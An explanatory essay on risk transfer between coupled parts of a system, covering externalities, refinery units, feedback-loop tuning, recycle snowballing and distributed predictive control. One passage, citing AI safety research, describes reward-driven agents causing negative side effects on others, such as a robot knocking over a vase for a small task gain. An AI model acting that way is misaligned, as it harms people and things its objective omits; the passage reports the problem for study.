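# How optimizing one part of a system can shift risk onto its neighbors

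## What it means to move a risk instead of removing it

Risk transfer lowers the expected loss of one part of a system by raising the expected loss of another. (Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.) Risk removal lowers the loss in one place without raising it anywhere else. The difference matters wherever people divide a large system into parts and judge each part by its own results, as they do in factories, power grids, supply chains and, more recently, teams of AI agents. Either change can improve a part's results, and the part's own figures look the same afterwards.

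Risk managers also use the phrase for something harmless. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists transferring a risk as an ordinary response to it, alongside accepting, avoiding, mitigating and sharing it. This is usually done through insurance, where the insurer agrees to take on the risk for a premium. In most of the transfers that cause trouble, the party receiving the risk has neither agreed to it nor been paid for it.

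For example, crude oil entering a refinery first goes through a desalter, which mixes it with water so that the salt passes into the water, then lets the two separate. *Impact of Opportunity Crudes on Desalter Operation and Wastewater Treatment Performance* describes how the oil then goes to the distillation column and the salty water (brine) to the wastewater treatment plant. When the separation goes badly, oil leaves with the brine. Suppose management judges the desalter's operators only on how much salt is left in the crude. With a difficult batch, the easiest way to keep that figure low may be to let off-specification brine, full of oil and solids, flow to the wastewater plant. According to DigitalRefining's *Overcoming wastewater challenges of opportunity crude processing*, the extra load from difficult crudes can overwhelm some wastewater plants and force a cut in production, even when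 the desalter is working well.

The desalter is the unit, the part of a system whose performance determines an optimizer's score. The optimizer may be an operator, a manager, a control program or an AI agent. The wastewater plant is a neighbor, which is any other part of the system, or any outsider, whose outcomes depend on what the unit does. That dependence is called a coupling. It can run through material, as in this case, or through energy, orders, data or shared state, and it can reach far. Thornhill, Bauer and Meaburn (2005) point out in *Cause and effect analysis of chemical processes* that disturbances in continuous chemical processes can cause secondary upsets in remote parts of a plant. The salt figure is a local objective because it counts only the desalter's outcomes. A system objective would also count outcomes for the wastewater plant and for people living downriver of the outfall.

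### One unit and one neighbor in numbers

A small model makes the conflict between the two objectives exact. A unit faces an expected loss of 10 points. Its optimizer can move an amount s of that loss, anywhere from 0 to 10, to a single neighbor. Moving it takes work, and the handling cost, s²/20, grows faster than the amount moved. The unit's own cost is then

10 − s + s²/20.

Once the unit has moved s points of risk, moving another saves it 1 and adds about s/10 in handling costs. The saving exceeds the added cost until s reaches 10, so an optimizer that minimizes the unit's own cost moves all 10 points. That cost falls from 10 to 10 − 10 + 5 = 5, so by its own measure the unit has halved its risk.

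The neighbor's side of the account has one more number in it. Each point moved costs the neighbor m points, which makes the total for both

10 − s + s²/20 + ms.

When m = 1.5, the hazard does more damage where it ends up than where it began. The neighbor loses 15 and the unit still bears 5, so the total doubles from 10 to 20.

With m = 0.4, the neighbor copes with the hazard better than the unit does, perhaps because it has the right equipment. Moving everything now gives a total of 5 + 4 = 9, which is lower than the 10 with no transfer, but the unit still moves too much because it ignores m. Moving more risk lowers the total across both parties only until 1 = s/10 + 0.4, at s = 6, where the total is 10 − 6 + 1.8 + 2.4 = 8.2. Some transfer is therefore efficient, and banning it would leave the total 1.8 points higher than it needs to be.

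| Cost to the neighbor per point moved (m) | Best amount to move | Best total | Total when the unit moves all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 8.2 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 9.55 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The top row shows risk removal, where the hazard leaves the unit and hurts nobody. At m = 1, the hazard does the same damage in either place, but the total still rises by 5 because of handling. When m is between 0.5 and 1, a modest transfer would help, but a full transfer leaves the two parties worse off together than no transfer would. The unit's own cost is 5 in every row, so an auditor who saw only the unit's books could not tell the rows apart.

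### The cost that the actor's objective leaves out

Economists call the missing term, ms, an externality, meaning a cost that an action imposes on others and that the actor's objective leaves out. Medema (2020), in *Exceptional and Unimportant*, traces the idea to Malthus, Mill and Sidgwick, who saw self-interested business harming bystanders and doubted that markets would correct it. The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou gave the idea analytical form in books published in 1912 and 1920, but his colleagues paid it almost no attention until the 1950s.

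In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou distinguished an investment's private net product, which goes to the investor, from its social net product, which includes the effects on everyone. For example, a landowner preserves game, and his rabbits overrun the farm next door. If the two men are landlord and tenant, they can adjust the rent to account for the damage. If they are strangers, they have no contract through which to charge the landowner for it. For such cases Pigou proposed state taxes and subsidies, the forerunners of today's charges and caps. He doubted that a good whole could come from "a combination of separate treatments of the parts", and compared a town built by independent speculators to a picture in which a different artist paints each square inch.

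In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase objected that this framing leaves out half the problem. He argued that harm is reciprocal, since protecting the neighbor hurts the actor, and that the task is to avoid the more serious harm. His railway example has the same structure as the m = 0.4 case. One train a day provides services worth $150 a year, and two provide $250 in total. Each train costs $50 a year to run, and its sparks burn $60 of crops. A railway that does not have to compensate the farmers runs both. The first train adds 150 − 50 − 60 = $40 to total production. The second adds $100 of services but $110 of costs, so it reduces total production by $10.

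Coase rejected the idea that the railway should therefore pay for the crops. A farmer who is sure of compensation does not care whether his wheat burns or sells, so he keeps planting land he would otherwise have left idle, and the fires destroy more. The model treats m as a constant, but in Coase's case the neighbor partly determines it and can sometimes avoid the damage more cheaply than the unit can.

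An externality doesn't always call for a remedy. At the best point of the m = 0.4 case, the neighbor still bears 2.4 points, and removing them would leave the unit 4.2 points worse off. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure II* credits a 1962 paper by James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine with asking whether actors must be made to account for all such third-party effects. Moving from the unit's choice to the best one gains 0.8 points, so a rule that costs more than that to design and police does net harm. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, thought that remedies usually do cost more than they gain, so most such harms are best left alone. He said he had avoided the word "externality" in 1960 because readers took it as a call for government action. He conceded that his view rests on a factual claim about the cost of remedies, and that claim may well be false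 inside a single firm or computer system, where one owner can change every unit's objective.

### When a transfer does harm

A transfer of risk is harmful only when three conditions hold together: a coupling carries the hazard to the neighbor, the objective omits the neighbor, and the neighbor loses more than the unit gains. Without the coupling, the hazard can't reach the neighbor. If the objective includes the neighbor's loss, the same optimizer stops at 6 points, or at none.

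The third condition applies to each step of a transfer as well as to the whole. With m = 0.4, the complete move from 0 to 10 looks acceptable because the unit gains 5 and the neighbor loses 4. But in the last stretch, from 6 to 10, the unit gains 0.8 and the neighbor loses 1.6. The result also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Pigou warned against treating the losses of canal owners as a social cost of building railways, since customers gain what the old producers lose through lower prices.

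Moving a risk can increase the total. In *Redistributing Risk*, Whipple (1985) reports an analysis of nine systems for controlling the liquid and gaseous effluents of nuclear power plants, six of them in use in French reactors. In eight of the nine, the workers who installed or monitored the system received a larger radiation dose than the public avoided. In two, the workers' dose was 400 times larger. Whipple did not conclude that the systems were a mistake, because workers and the public differ greatly in how well they are informed about their risks, whether they consent to them and how they are compensated. I think consent can justify a transfer, but the total dose still rose in those eight systems.

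Making and installing safety equipment exposes people to risk, even when the equipment removes a hazard. Stuart Black and Friedrich Niehaus, whose 1979 estimate Whipple also cites, used West German data to estimate that this work causes one death, or the equivalent in lost working days, for about every $33 million spent. When equipment costs more than that per life saved, adding more of it raises the total risk.

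Regulators can be in the unit's position too. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's book *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), follows their explanation of why agencies overlook the risks that their own rules create. The people who bear those risks often fall outside the agency's mandate, so nobody represents them when the rule is made, and the harm becomes an externality of the rule.

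None of this requires intent. The formula that the unit's optimizer minimizes does not contain m, so the optimizer sets s = 10 whether the neighbor loses nothing or loses 15. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described the same structure in AI systems and listed "negative side effects" among five practical research problems. Others had already discussed the problem informally in terms of "low impact agents". In the paper's example, a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, so it will probably knock over a vase of water that stands in the way. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else, and that the agent may then cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. A designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but can hardly add one for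 every object and person the robot might harm.

Making an agent more competent does not remove the side effects that come from its reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, define these as the side effects that would still occur if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for that reward. They explain that rewards often omit such effects because designers can foresee most of what bears on the task, but the reward must also cover everything else that could go wrong. Impact measures try to cover all of this at once by penalizing an agent for how much it changes the world. Amodei and colleagues regard side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, which are what really matter, since an agent has no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

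### Four places a hazard can go

The desalter's brine goes to a downstream unit, the most familiar destination for a shifted risk. The same refinery can also move risk upstream, because its wastewater plant skims oil off the water and can send it back to the crude unit. This recovered oil is an emulsion that holds water and solids. In a discussion published by the refiners' association AFPM, a speaker from Nalco Champion warned that returning it untreated causes a "massive upset". Operators at either end can clear a local problem by sending the solids to the other unit, but the solids then circulate between the two.

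A hazard can also move into an unmeasured variable, a quantity that matters but that no sensor, metric or reward records. Weatherstripping saves energy, which reduces the hazards of producing it, but it also traps radon, a radioactive gas, indoors. Whipple cites an estimate that cutting the air leaking into homes by 20 percent would cause around 200 more lung cancers per million people exposed, over their lifetimes. Whipple also notes that the officials who promoted conservation had not considered indoor air. In Graham and Wiener's typology, as Esty summarizes it, this would be a "risk substitution" if the same people bear the new risk. A "risk transfer" moves the same type of risk to a different population, and a "risk transformation" changes both the type and the population. The wider sense of risk transfer, any shift of expected loss onto a neighbor, covers both of these categories.

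Finally, risk can move to a later time. Pigou observed that a farmer near the end of his lease often takes so much out of the land that its yield stays markedly lower for some years. The loss appears after the lease ends and falls on the landlord or the next tenant. Penalties for returning land in poor condition shift part of that loss back to the farmer. Flood control can also move risk to a later time, but without a contract that shifts any of it back. According to Whipple, Gilbert White's study of natural hazards found that a massive American dam-building program encouraged people to settle on flood plains. The dams held back the frequent small floods, but the rare large ones then did more damage than floods had done before the program began.

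## Control loops that pass disturbances to the next unit

Feedback loops in a chemical plant continuously and automatically move disturbances from one unit to another. In each loop, a sensor measures a controlled variable, such as the liquid level in a tank, and a controller compares the reading with a target called the setpoint. When the two differ, the controller adjusts a manipulated variable, usually the flow through a valve, to bring the reading back to the setpoint. A disturbance is any outside change that pushes the controlled variable off its setpoint, such as a surge in the tank's inflow.

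To keep the level still during a surge, the controller has to let the extra liquid out as fast as it comes in. The surge then appears in the outflow, which is the next unit's inflow. Control Global's *When is Reducing Variability Wrong?* (2018) states the general principle that control loops transfer variability from the controlled variable to the manipulated one rather than eliminating it. Holding the level steadier therefore passes more of the surge to the next unit, and an engineer can learn little from a smooth level chart about how the loop affects the rest of the plant.

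Whether that matters depends on what lies downstream. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, swings in the tank's outflow have no consequences if it drains into a large storage tank, but they are usually major upsets if it feeds another process unit. Williams (1993), in *Management of variation in plant-wide process control system design and analysis*, warned that a control system that rejects local disturbances well may move the variation to a more critical place. In the earlier model, m can be close to zero or well above 1, and the loop behaves the same way in both cases.

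### A buffer tank in numbers

Plants put buffer tanks (also called surge tanks) between units to smooth the flow. Suppose such a tank has a cross-section A of 10 m², and its inflow swings by 1 m³/min either side of the average at a frequency ω of 0.5 radians per minute, or one full swing about every 13 minutes. The controller raises the outflow by K m³/min for every metre that the level h rises above its setpoint. K is the controller's gain, and choosing it is part of what engineers call tuning. With h and the inflow q both measured from their averages, the volume balance is

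A · dh/dt = q − Kh.

The level then swings by 1/√(K² + A²ω²) metres either side of the setpoint, and the outflow by K times as much.

| Gain K (m³/min per metre) | Swing in level (m) | Swing in outflow (m³/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Someone who looked only at the tank's level would choose K = 10, which more than halves the swing in level but sends over four times as much of the disturbance downstream. With K = 1, the tank absorbs most of the disturbance by filling and emptying. A 20 cm movement in the level is harmless as long as the tank neither overflows nor runs dry, so this setting comes close to removing the hazard. According to AIChE's *Utilize Process Capacity and Controller Tuning to Attenuate Process Variability* (2017), tuning can make a 10,000-gallon tank act like a 100-gallon one.

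Loose tuning has a limit, because whatever flows in must eventually flow out. If the inflow rises by 1 m³/min and stays there, the level must rise 1/K metres before the outflow matches the inflow, which is 10 cm at K = 10 and 1 metre at K = 1. Slow swings also get through, and at a tenth of the original frequency even the K = 1 tank passes on 89 percent of the swing.

Many industrial controllers therefore add integral action, which keeps adjusting the valve until the level is back at its setpoint and the tank has room for the next surge. But after a lasting rise in inflow, as Gupta and Kaistha explain in *A Non-linear PI Averaging Level Controller for Plantwide Systems*, the outflow must exceed the new inflow for a while to drain the liquid that has built up. The second unit thus receives a bigger change than the first did, and the overshoot grows along a chain of units. Gupta and Kaistha's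 controller acts gently on small surges and firmly when the level nears an alarm limit. In a simulated plant that makes dimethyl ether from methanol, it used 8.25 percent less energy than a fixed-gain controller without integral action, because steadier flows allowed the plant to run closer to its purity and temperature limits. Ordinary integral action also reduced energy use by 1.7 percent, so the overshoot isn't always a reason to avoid it.

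Automatic tuning can steady the variables it scores by making others fluctuate more. Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning*, had the language model GPT-5.4 write the control software for a simulated gas preheater. One loop holds the pressure by changing the outlet flow, and the other holds the temperature by changing the heat input. An optimization program then tuned both loops over 55 trial runs, using a score that counted only errors in pressure and temperature. The average pressure error fell by 33 percent. To achieve this, the optimizer raised one gain in the pressure loop to its upper limit, and the outlet flow and heat input moved more than before. The software recorded that movement but left it out of the score. This was a single simulated run with no downstream unit in the model, so it shows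 the transfer but doesn't measure any harm it might cause.

### Ranking loops by what they transfer

A typical plant has hundreds or thousands of loops, and maintenance engineers need to know which to improve first. Farenzena, Trierweiler and Shah, in *Variability Matrix*, proposed ranking them by their effect on the whole plant. Each column of the matrix stands for a loop that engineers might retune to its best achievable performance. Each row stands for a "main loop", one that directly controls a product specification. The entry in row i and column j is

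(variance of i now − variance of i after retuning j) ÷ variance of i now.

A positive entry means loop i becomes steadier, and a negative one means it receives variation from loop j. Multiplying each row by the monetary value of steadiness in that loop, then summing each column, gives the benefit of retuning that column's loop.

In one of the paper's examples, retuning loop 1 cuts its own variance by 70 percent and raises loop 2's by 30 percent. Retuning loop 2 cuts its own variance by 80 percent and raises loop 1's by 60 percent. If eliminating all the variance were worth 100 in loop 1 and 50 in loop 2, retuning loop 1 would bring a net gain of 70 − 15 = 55. Retuning loop 2 would gain 40 and lose 60, leaving the plant 20 worse off even though loop 2's own variance fell by the larger percentage.

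The same pattern appeared when Farenzena and colleagues simulated a well-known model of a pilot-scale distillation column. Better control at the top of the column was worth +52, and better control at the bottom −5. The pattern was less clear in their simulation of Shell's benchmark heavy-oil fractionator. Tightening the first of its three loops raised the variance of all three, including its own, by 12 to 39 percent, while tightening the third lowered all three by 26 to 32 percent. Interaction between loops can therefore reduce overall variability as well as move it from one loop to another.

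Both case studies used hypothetical prices, so they demonstrate the ranking method but don't establish what a working plant would save. The matrix depends on the pattern of disturbances, so two plants with identical equipment and controllers can have completely different matrices, and a ranking may go out of date when the feed changes. A companion matrix measures the effect of loosening each loop, because some loops help the plant most by acting as buffers.

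### The snowball effect in plants that recycle

Recycling can turn a small disturbance into a large one. In a common design, a reactor converts only part of a raw material into product on the first pass. A distillation column then separates out the unreacted material and sends it back to the reactor. In this arrangement, a slight increase in fresh feed can cause a huge increase in the recycle stream. William Luyben, a chemical engineer at Lehigh University, called this the "snowball effect" in 1994.

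Wu and Yu, in *Reactor/Separator Processes with Recycle*, traced the cause to how the control system shares out the extra work. The reaction rate depends on the reactor's temperature, the amount of liquid in it and the fraction z of that liquid that is raw material. Conventional control holds the temperature and the level constant, so when more feed arrives, only z can rise. Ten percent more feed requires a z that is ten percent higher. The column then receives more liquid, with more raw material in every litre of it, and has to send all the excess back. The recycle flow D follows from the fresh feed F by a mass balance,

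D = F(z − 0.0105)/(0.95 − z),

where 0.0105 and 0.95 are the fractions of raw material in the finished product and in the recycle stream. The denominator shrinks as z grows.

| Increase in fresh feed | z | Increase in recycle flow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 36% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 86% |
| 30% | 0.65 | 155% |
| 90% | 0.95 | no finite flow is enough |

The full simulation by Wu and Yu behaved in much the same way. A 10 percent change in feed moved the recycle flow by about 30 percent in either direction. When they raised the feed by 30 percent, the recycle valve, which they had sized for twice the normal flow, opened fully and the product missed its specification. The reactor's level and temperature loops can appear to work very well throughout, even though the reactor no longer absorbs its share of the disturbance and the column has to handle the rest.

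Luyben's remedy was to fix the flow leaving the reactor and let the reactor's level vary. This steadies the recycle stream but shifts the disturbance to the reactor. A 10 percent change in feed now moves the reactor level by about 20 percent, and in the 30 percent test the reactor nearly overflowed. Wu and Yu proposed a balanced scheme in which the reactor's contents and the column's flows all grow in proportion to the feed, and it passed the same test. At the other extreme, a structure that held the recycle flow fixed could accept only 3 percent more feed, although the usual measure of interaction between control loops had indicated no problem.

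Yu later co-wrote an objection that applies to both his own scheme and Luyben's. Larsson, Skogestad and Yu (1999), in *Control of reactor and separator with recycle*, argue that the snowball is more a design problem than a control problem, because it arises when the reactor is too small for the feed. A liquid-phase reactor is usually most profitable when full, since more of the material then reacts on each pass. Any scheme that leaves room for the level to rise therefore loses some income every day to guard against an occasional surge. Larsson, Govatsmark and colleagues (2003), in *Control structure selection for Reactor, Separator and Recycle Processes*, conclude that this loss makes many of the published control structures economically unattractive.

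*An industrial and academic perspective on plantwide control* (Downs and Skogestad, 2011) describes a similar runaway at an Eastman Chemical plant that makes esters and washes leftover alcohol out of them in an extraction column. When the column received too much feed, more alcohol passed to the final distillation. This increased the recycle stream, which added still more feed to the column. The runaway took 12 to 24 hours to develop fully and could end in flooded columns and hours of lost production. A rate that was safe one day could cause a runaway the next, so operators ran the plant below its best rate. Eastman then let operators set the production rate at the extraction column's own feed. If they set it too high, the column drew less from the units upstream and stayed stable. Once a mistake no longer meant losing half a shift, operators ran the plant closer to its maximum rate.

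### Bode's sensitivity integral

Feedback also faces a trade-off inside a single loop, where no neighbor is involved. A loop's sensitivity S at a given frequency is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback, divided by its size without. Values below 1 mean that feedback suppresses the disturbance, and values above 1 mean that it makes things worse. Hendrik Bode, an early theorist of feedback, showed that for a stable system

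∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

Suppressing disturbances at some frequencies gives negative logarithms, which amplification at other frequencies must offset. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises the surface elsewhere. Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, compared the control designer to a ditch digger who moves dirt around but never gets rid of any.

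Suppose a loop cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at all frequencies up to 1 radian per minute. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.3, so this reduction has an area of 2.3, which an equal area of amplification at higher frequencies must balance. The amplification would hardly matter if it were spread over a very wide range, but Stein points out that real sensors, valves and computers respond predictably only up to some "available bandwidth", and nearly all the amplification has to happen below it. If that limit is 3 radians per minute, the loop must amplify disturbances between 1 and 3 by a factor of about 3.2 on (geometric) average. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the constraint to how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it.

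The result assumes that the system is linear, that it has one controlled variable and one manipulated variable, and that the plant and controller both stop responding at high enough frequencies. If the system is unstable without feedback, like a stick balanced on a fingertip, the integral is positive, so the loop amplifies disturbances more than it suppresses them overall.

Bode's integral concerns frequencies within one loop, not effects on neighboring units. In the idealized buffer tank, for example, the controller acts instantly, so the integral's assumption about high frequencies fails, and feedback does not amplify the level's response at any frequency. The tank still passes 89 percent of the swing to the next unit when K = 10. With a slow valve or sensor, the integral does apply to the level, but that is a separate problem from passing the swing on.

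### Choosing what to hold steady

Better tuning alone can't fix a loop that controls the wrong variable. In plantwide control structure design, designers first decide which variables to control and which valves to use across the whole plant. Skogestad (2011), in *Plant-Wide Control Approach*, sets out a procedure that begins by defining a single cost for the plant, typically the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the products, subject to limits on equipment, safety and the environment. Designers then find the cheapest way to run the plant under each disturbance they expect. Where the optimum is at a limit, such as a maximum temperature, they control the limited variable directly.

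For the remaining degrees of freedom, the designers look for "self-optimizing" variables, which keep the plant close to its economic optimum when controllers hold them constant. Next they choose where to set the production rate, ideally near the bottleneck, as Eastman eventually did. They then choose the valves and loops that stop levels, pressures and temperatures from drifting. Because the designers choose each loop's local target with the whole plant in mind, the loop can pursue that target once the plant is running.

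In principle, one central controller could optimize the whole plant continuously. Skogestad (2012), in *Economic Plant-wide Control*, thought it safe to assume that no normal-sized plant would ever use one, because simple loops work acceptably and take far less effort to model and tune. Plants instead use layers of controllers. Basic loops act within seconds, and a supervisory layer adjusts their setpoints over minutes, often with predictive controllers, which can compete with each other. Researchers are still studying how to choose which variables to control. *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (2026) gives conditions under which a perfect set of self-optimizing variables exists, but its analysis covers only steady operation, not the swings between steady states.

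Eastman's engineers use a simpler rule, which is to send disturbances to places that are insensitive to them. Downs and Skogestad illustrate it with a column that uses a solvent to extract acid from water. The acid content of the feed varies by 1 percentage point either side of 30, and the aim is to keep the product steady. A controller must also hold the boundary between the water and solvent layers in place. If it does so by changing the feed flow, the product's acid content varies by 0.856 points. If it changes the outflow of leftover water instead, the variation falls to 0.506 with the same equipment and the same disturbance, because more of the disturbance leaves with a byproduct, where it does less harm. Neither version met the target of 0.33, so the rule was a good start, but the column still needed a more systematic design.

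## Controllers that know about each other and still destabilize the plant

Simple control loops pass variability to their neighbors partly because they have no information about those neighbors. The predictive controllers in a plant's supervisory layer can each use a model of how neighboring units affect their own, and can receive the neighbors' plans before acting. In simulations of a distillation column, a reactor with a separator, and a power network, controllers with all of this information still made the system unstable because each one optimized only its own unit's objective.

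In model predictive control (MPC), the controller measures the state of its unit at each time step. It then uses a mathematical model to predict how the unit would respond to different sequences of inputs, such as valve positions or heating rates, over a fixed number of future steps called the horizon. Among the sequences that respect equipment and safety limits, it picks the one that minimizes a predicted objective, usually a weighted sum of squared deviations from target and squared control effort. The controller applies only the first input of that sequence. At the next step it measures and optimizes again, so it can correct for prediction errors.

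### Four ways to control several units

Rawlings and Stewart (2007), in *Coordinating Multiple Optimization-Based Controllers*, compared four ways of applying MPC to a plant with several units.

| Design | Controllers | Each controller's model covers | Each controller minimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | One | The whole plant | The whole plant's cost |
| Decentralized | One per unit | Its own unit | Its own unit's cost |
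| Communication-based | One per unit | Its own unit and the neighbors' effects on it | Its own unit's cost |
| Cooperative | One per unit | Its own unit and the effects between units | The whole plant's cost |

In the communication-based and cooperative designs, the controllers exchange plans within each time step. Each one sends its planned inputs, recalculates them using the other controllers' plans, and sends the result. One such round is called an iteration. When the plans stop changing or time runs out, each controller applies the first input of its latest plan.

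Centralized control performs best in theory because it accounts for every interaction. In *Cooperative distributed model predictive control* (2010), Stewart, Venkat and colleagues write that the objections to it are often organizational, because every unit would depend on one controller that is hard to coordinate and maintain. Venkat, Rawlings and Wright also note, in *Stability and optimality of distributed model predictive control* (2005), that different organizations may own different parts of a network, which makes it impractical to share everything a central controller needs. Communication-based control looks like a sensible compromise because each unit keeps its own controller and goal.

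### Two units in numbers

Suppose each of two units has one input, u, and its output also depends on the other unit's input:

output of unit i = u_i + k·u_j.

Each controller adjusts its input to hold its own output at 1, and k is the strength of the coupling. For any given u_j, the best choice for unit i is u_i = 1 − k·u_j, which puts its output exactly on target. The controllers take turns, starting from u₂ = 0, and each has the correct k and the other's latest input.

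With k = 0.5, the successive inputs are 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and they settle at 0.67 each with both outputs on target. With k = 1.5, they are 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, and the swings keep growing.

Each time a controller removes an error from its own output, it creates an error k times as large in its neighbor's. With k = 1.5, an error of 0.5 in unit 2 becomes 0.75 in unit 1, then 1.125 back in unit 2. When k is below 1, the error shrinks with each correction. If both controllers move at the same time but only part of the way toward their best inputs, any difference between the two inputs still grows whenever k exceeds 1.

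Real inputs can't grow forever. If each must stay between −2 and 2, u₁ ends up at 2 and u₂ at −2. Unit 2 is then exactly on target, but unit 1 misses its target by 2, and its controller can't push its input any further.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can lower its own cost by changing only its choice. A Pareto optimum is a set of choices from which no party can lower its cost without raising another's. There are usually many Pareto optima, and Rawlings and Stewart use the one that minimizes an equally weighted sum of the units' costs. In the example without input limits, setting both inputs to 1/(1 + k) satisfies both definitions because both outputs hit their targets. At k = 1.5, each input is 0.4, but the controllers move away from this point unless they start exactly on it.

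Controllers can also settle at an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another set of inputs. Suppose each controller minimizes the sum of its squared error and its control effort, u². With k = 1.5 and no limits, the inputs now settle at about 0.29, and each unit's sum is 0.163. If both used 0.34, each sum would fall to 0.138. Neither controller chooses the larger input, because part of the benefit goes to the other unit.

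Now return to the original example and have both controllers minimize the sum of the two squared errors. The best input for unit i becomes

u_i = (1 + k − 2k·u_j)/(1 + k²).

With k = 1.5 and the same starting point, the first four inputs are 0.77, 0.06, 0.71 and 0.11. The total squared error never rises, and each move after the first cuts it by about 15 percent. Unit 2's first move raises its own error from 0.15 to 0.21 because this reduces unit 1's error from 0.23 to 0.14. The inputs slowly approach 0.4 each, and after ten moves by each controller they are still at 0.49 and 0.32.

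An engineer could also fix this example by swapping the two controllers' targets, because each input affects the other unit's output more than its own. The swap helps less as k approaches 1, because either arrangement then passes on nearly the whole error.

### Simulated plants and power networks

Rawlings and Stewart report three cases from Venkat's doctoral thesis: a distillation column, a reactor with a separator, and a mathematical example that is unstable without control. The figures are the total cost of controlling each system over a simulated run.

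| Design | Distillation column | Reactor and separator | Unstable example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 1.72 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| Decentralized | Unstable | Unstable | 3.53 |
| Communication-based | Unstable | Unstable | 3.53 |
| Cooperative, 1 iteration | 6.35 | 2.13 | 2.03 |
| Cooperative, 10 iterations | 1.74 | 2.01 | 1.80 |

In the third case, the objective function that the controllers minimize was 98.3 percent higher under decentralized control than under centralized control, and exchanging plans only reduced this gap to 98.2 percent. Cooperative control was stable every time. On the column, a single iteration left the objective more than three times higher than necessary, but ten iterations brought it within about 1 percent of the centralized result.

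Rawlings and Stewart stress that "none of the undesirable behavior is caused by a lack of knowledge". Every communication-based controller had complete information about how the others' actions would affect its unit but, as Venkat and colleagues point out, not about the others' objectives. In the two-unit example, having those objectives would let each controller calculate the equilibrium, 0.4, and go straight there. But finding the equilibrium does not guarantee stability. In *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games*, Tatarenko and Bemporad (2026) consider controllers that calculate a Nash equilibrium at every time step and apply its first actions. They note that such controllers can destabilize each other even when each one's own part of the system is stable.

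More rounds of communication may not help either. In a plant with seven inputs and two interacting units, Venkat and colleagues found that the communication-based plans had not converged after 100 iterations and that applying them made the plant unstable. One iteration of cooperative control stabilized it.

Power networks can behave the same way. Each area of a grid adjusts its generators to hold the frequency steady and keep the planned flow on its tie-lines, which connect it to other areas. In *Distributed MPC Strategies With Application to Power System Automatic Generation Control*, Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues (2008) simulated four connected areas, raising demand by 25 percent in one and cutting it by 25 percent in another. With communication-based control, the generator setpoints in these two areas swung repeatedly between their limits, and the network became unstable. Cooperative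 control came within 26 percent of the centralized cost after one iteration and within 4 percent after five.

In a network of two areas, communication-based control was stable, but its control cost was nearly 18 percent higher than that of a single iteration of cooperative control. The gap widened when Venkat and colleagues added a device that changes how easily power flows along the tie-line. Communication-based control then took nearly 400 seconds to absorb a rise in demand, compared with less than 80 for cooperative control. The researchers exaggerated the disturbance to show what happens when controllers reach their limits. Swings in demand as large as 25 percent would normally trigger emergency measures such as cutting off some customers.

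Sharing plans sometimes helps a great deal. Stewart and colleagues simulated two reactors and a separator with a recycle stream, and scored each control method on the control objective, where lower is better. Decentralized control scored 185, communication-based control 4.69, and centralized control 1.76. Cooperative control scored 3.12 after one iteration and 1.94 after ten. Sharing plans alone therefore closed over 98 percent of the gap between decentralized and centralized control in this plant. But Stewart and colleagues warn that communication-based control can perform worse than decentralized control when units interact strongly. Rawlings and Stewart expected such strong interaction to be unusual in large chemical plants, where material mostly flows from one unit to the next with smaller amounts of recycling.

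### Why a shared objective keeps the plant stable

Stewart and colleagues proved that cooperative control is stable by following a single number, the predicted cost for the whole plant.

Within a time step, each controller looks for the plan that minimizes this cost while the other plans stay fixed. It can always keep its previous plan, so its proposal never increases the predicted cost. The controllers then adopt a weighted average of all the proposals. With linear models and quadratic costs, the cost function is convex, so the cost of an average is never higher than the average of the costs. The predicted cost therefore can't rise from one iteration to the next, and the controllers can stop after any number of iterations.

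At the next time step, each controller drops the input it has just applied from the front of its plan and adds a zero at the end. This shifted plan still respects the limits. Its predicted cost is the old cost minus that of the completed step, because the original calculation already included what would happen beyond the horizon. The new round of planning starts from this shifted plan and can only lower the cost further, so the predicted cost keeps falling until the plant reaches its target. Engineers call a quantity that behaves this way a Lyapunov function, and finding one is a standard way to prove stability.

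This argument fails for communication-based control. Each controller's move lowers its own cost function but may raise a neighbor's by more, so in general no single function falls with every move. Tatarenko and Bemporad make the same point about predictive controllers with separate objectives. The exception is potential games, in which one function falls whenever a controller lowers its own cost function.

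The proof needs accurate linear models that cover each input's effect on every unit. It also needs controllers to carry out the plans they send and messages to arrive on time. Rawlings and Stewart expected that lost or delayed plans could destabilize a cooperative plant, and they listed this and model errors as unsolved problems. Stewart and colleagues extended the proof to plants where controllers must estimate the state from local measurements, provided the estimates converge.

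The controllers must also share a plant objective, with weights that set how much a loss in one unit counts against a gain in another. Rawlings and Stewart explain that within one company, this only requires rewriting the data in each controller's optimization problem, so a plant can keep its existing controllers and introduce cooperation in stages. Separate owners would have to negotiate the weights, and some might have to accept worse results in their own units.

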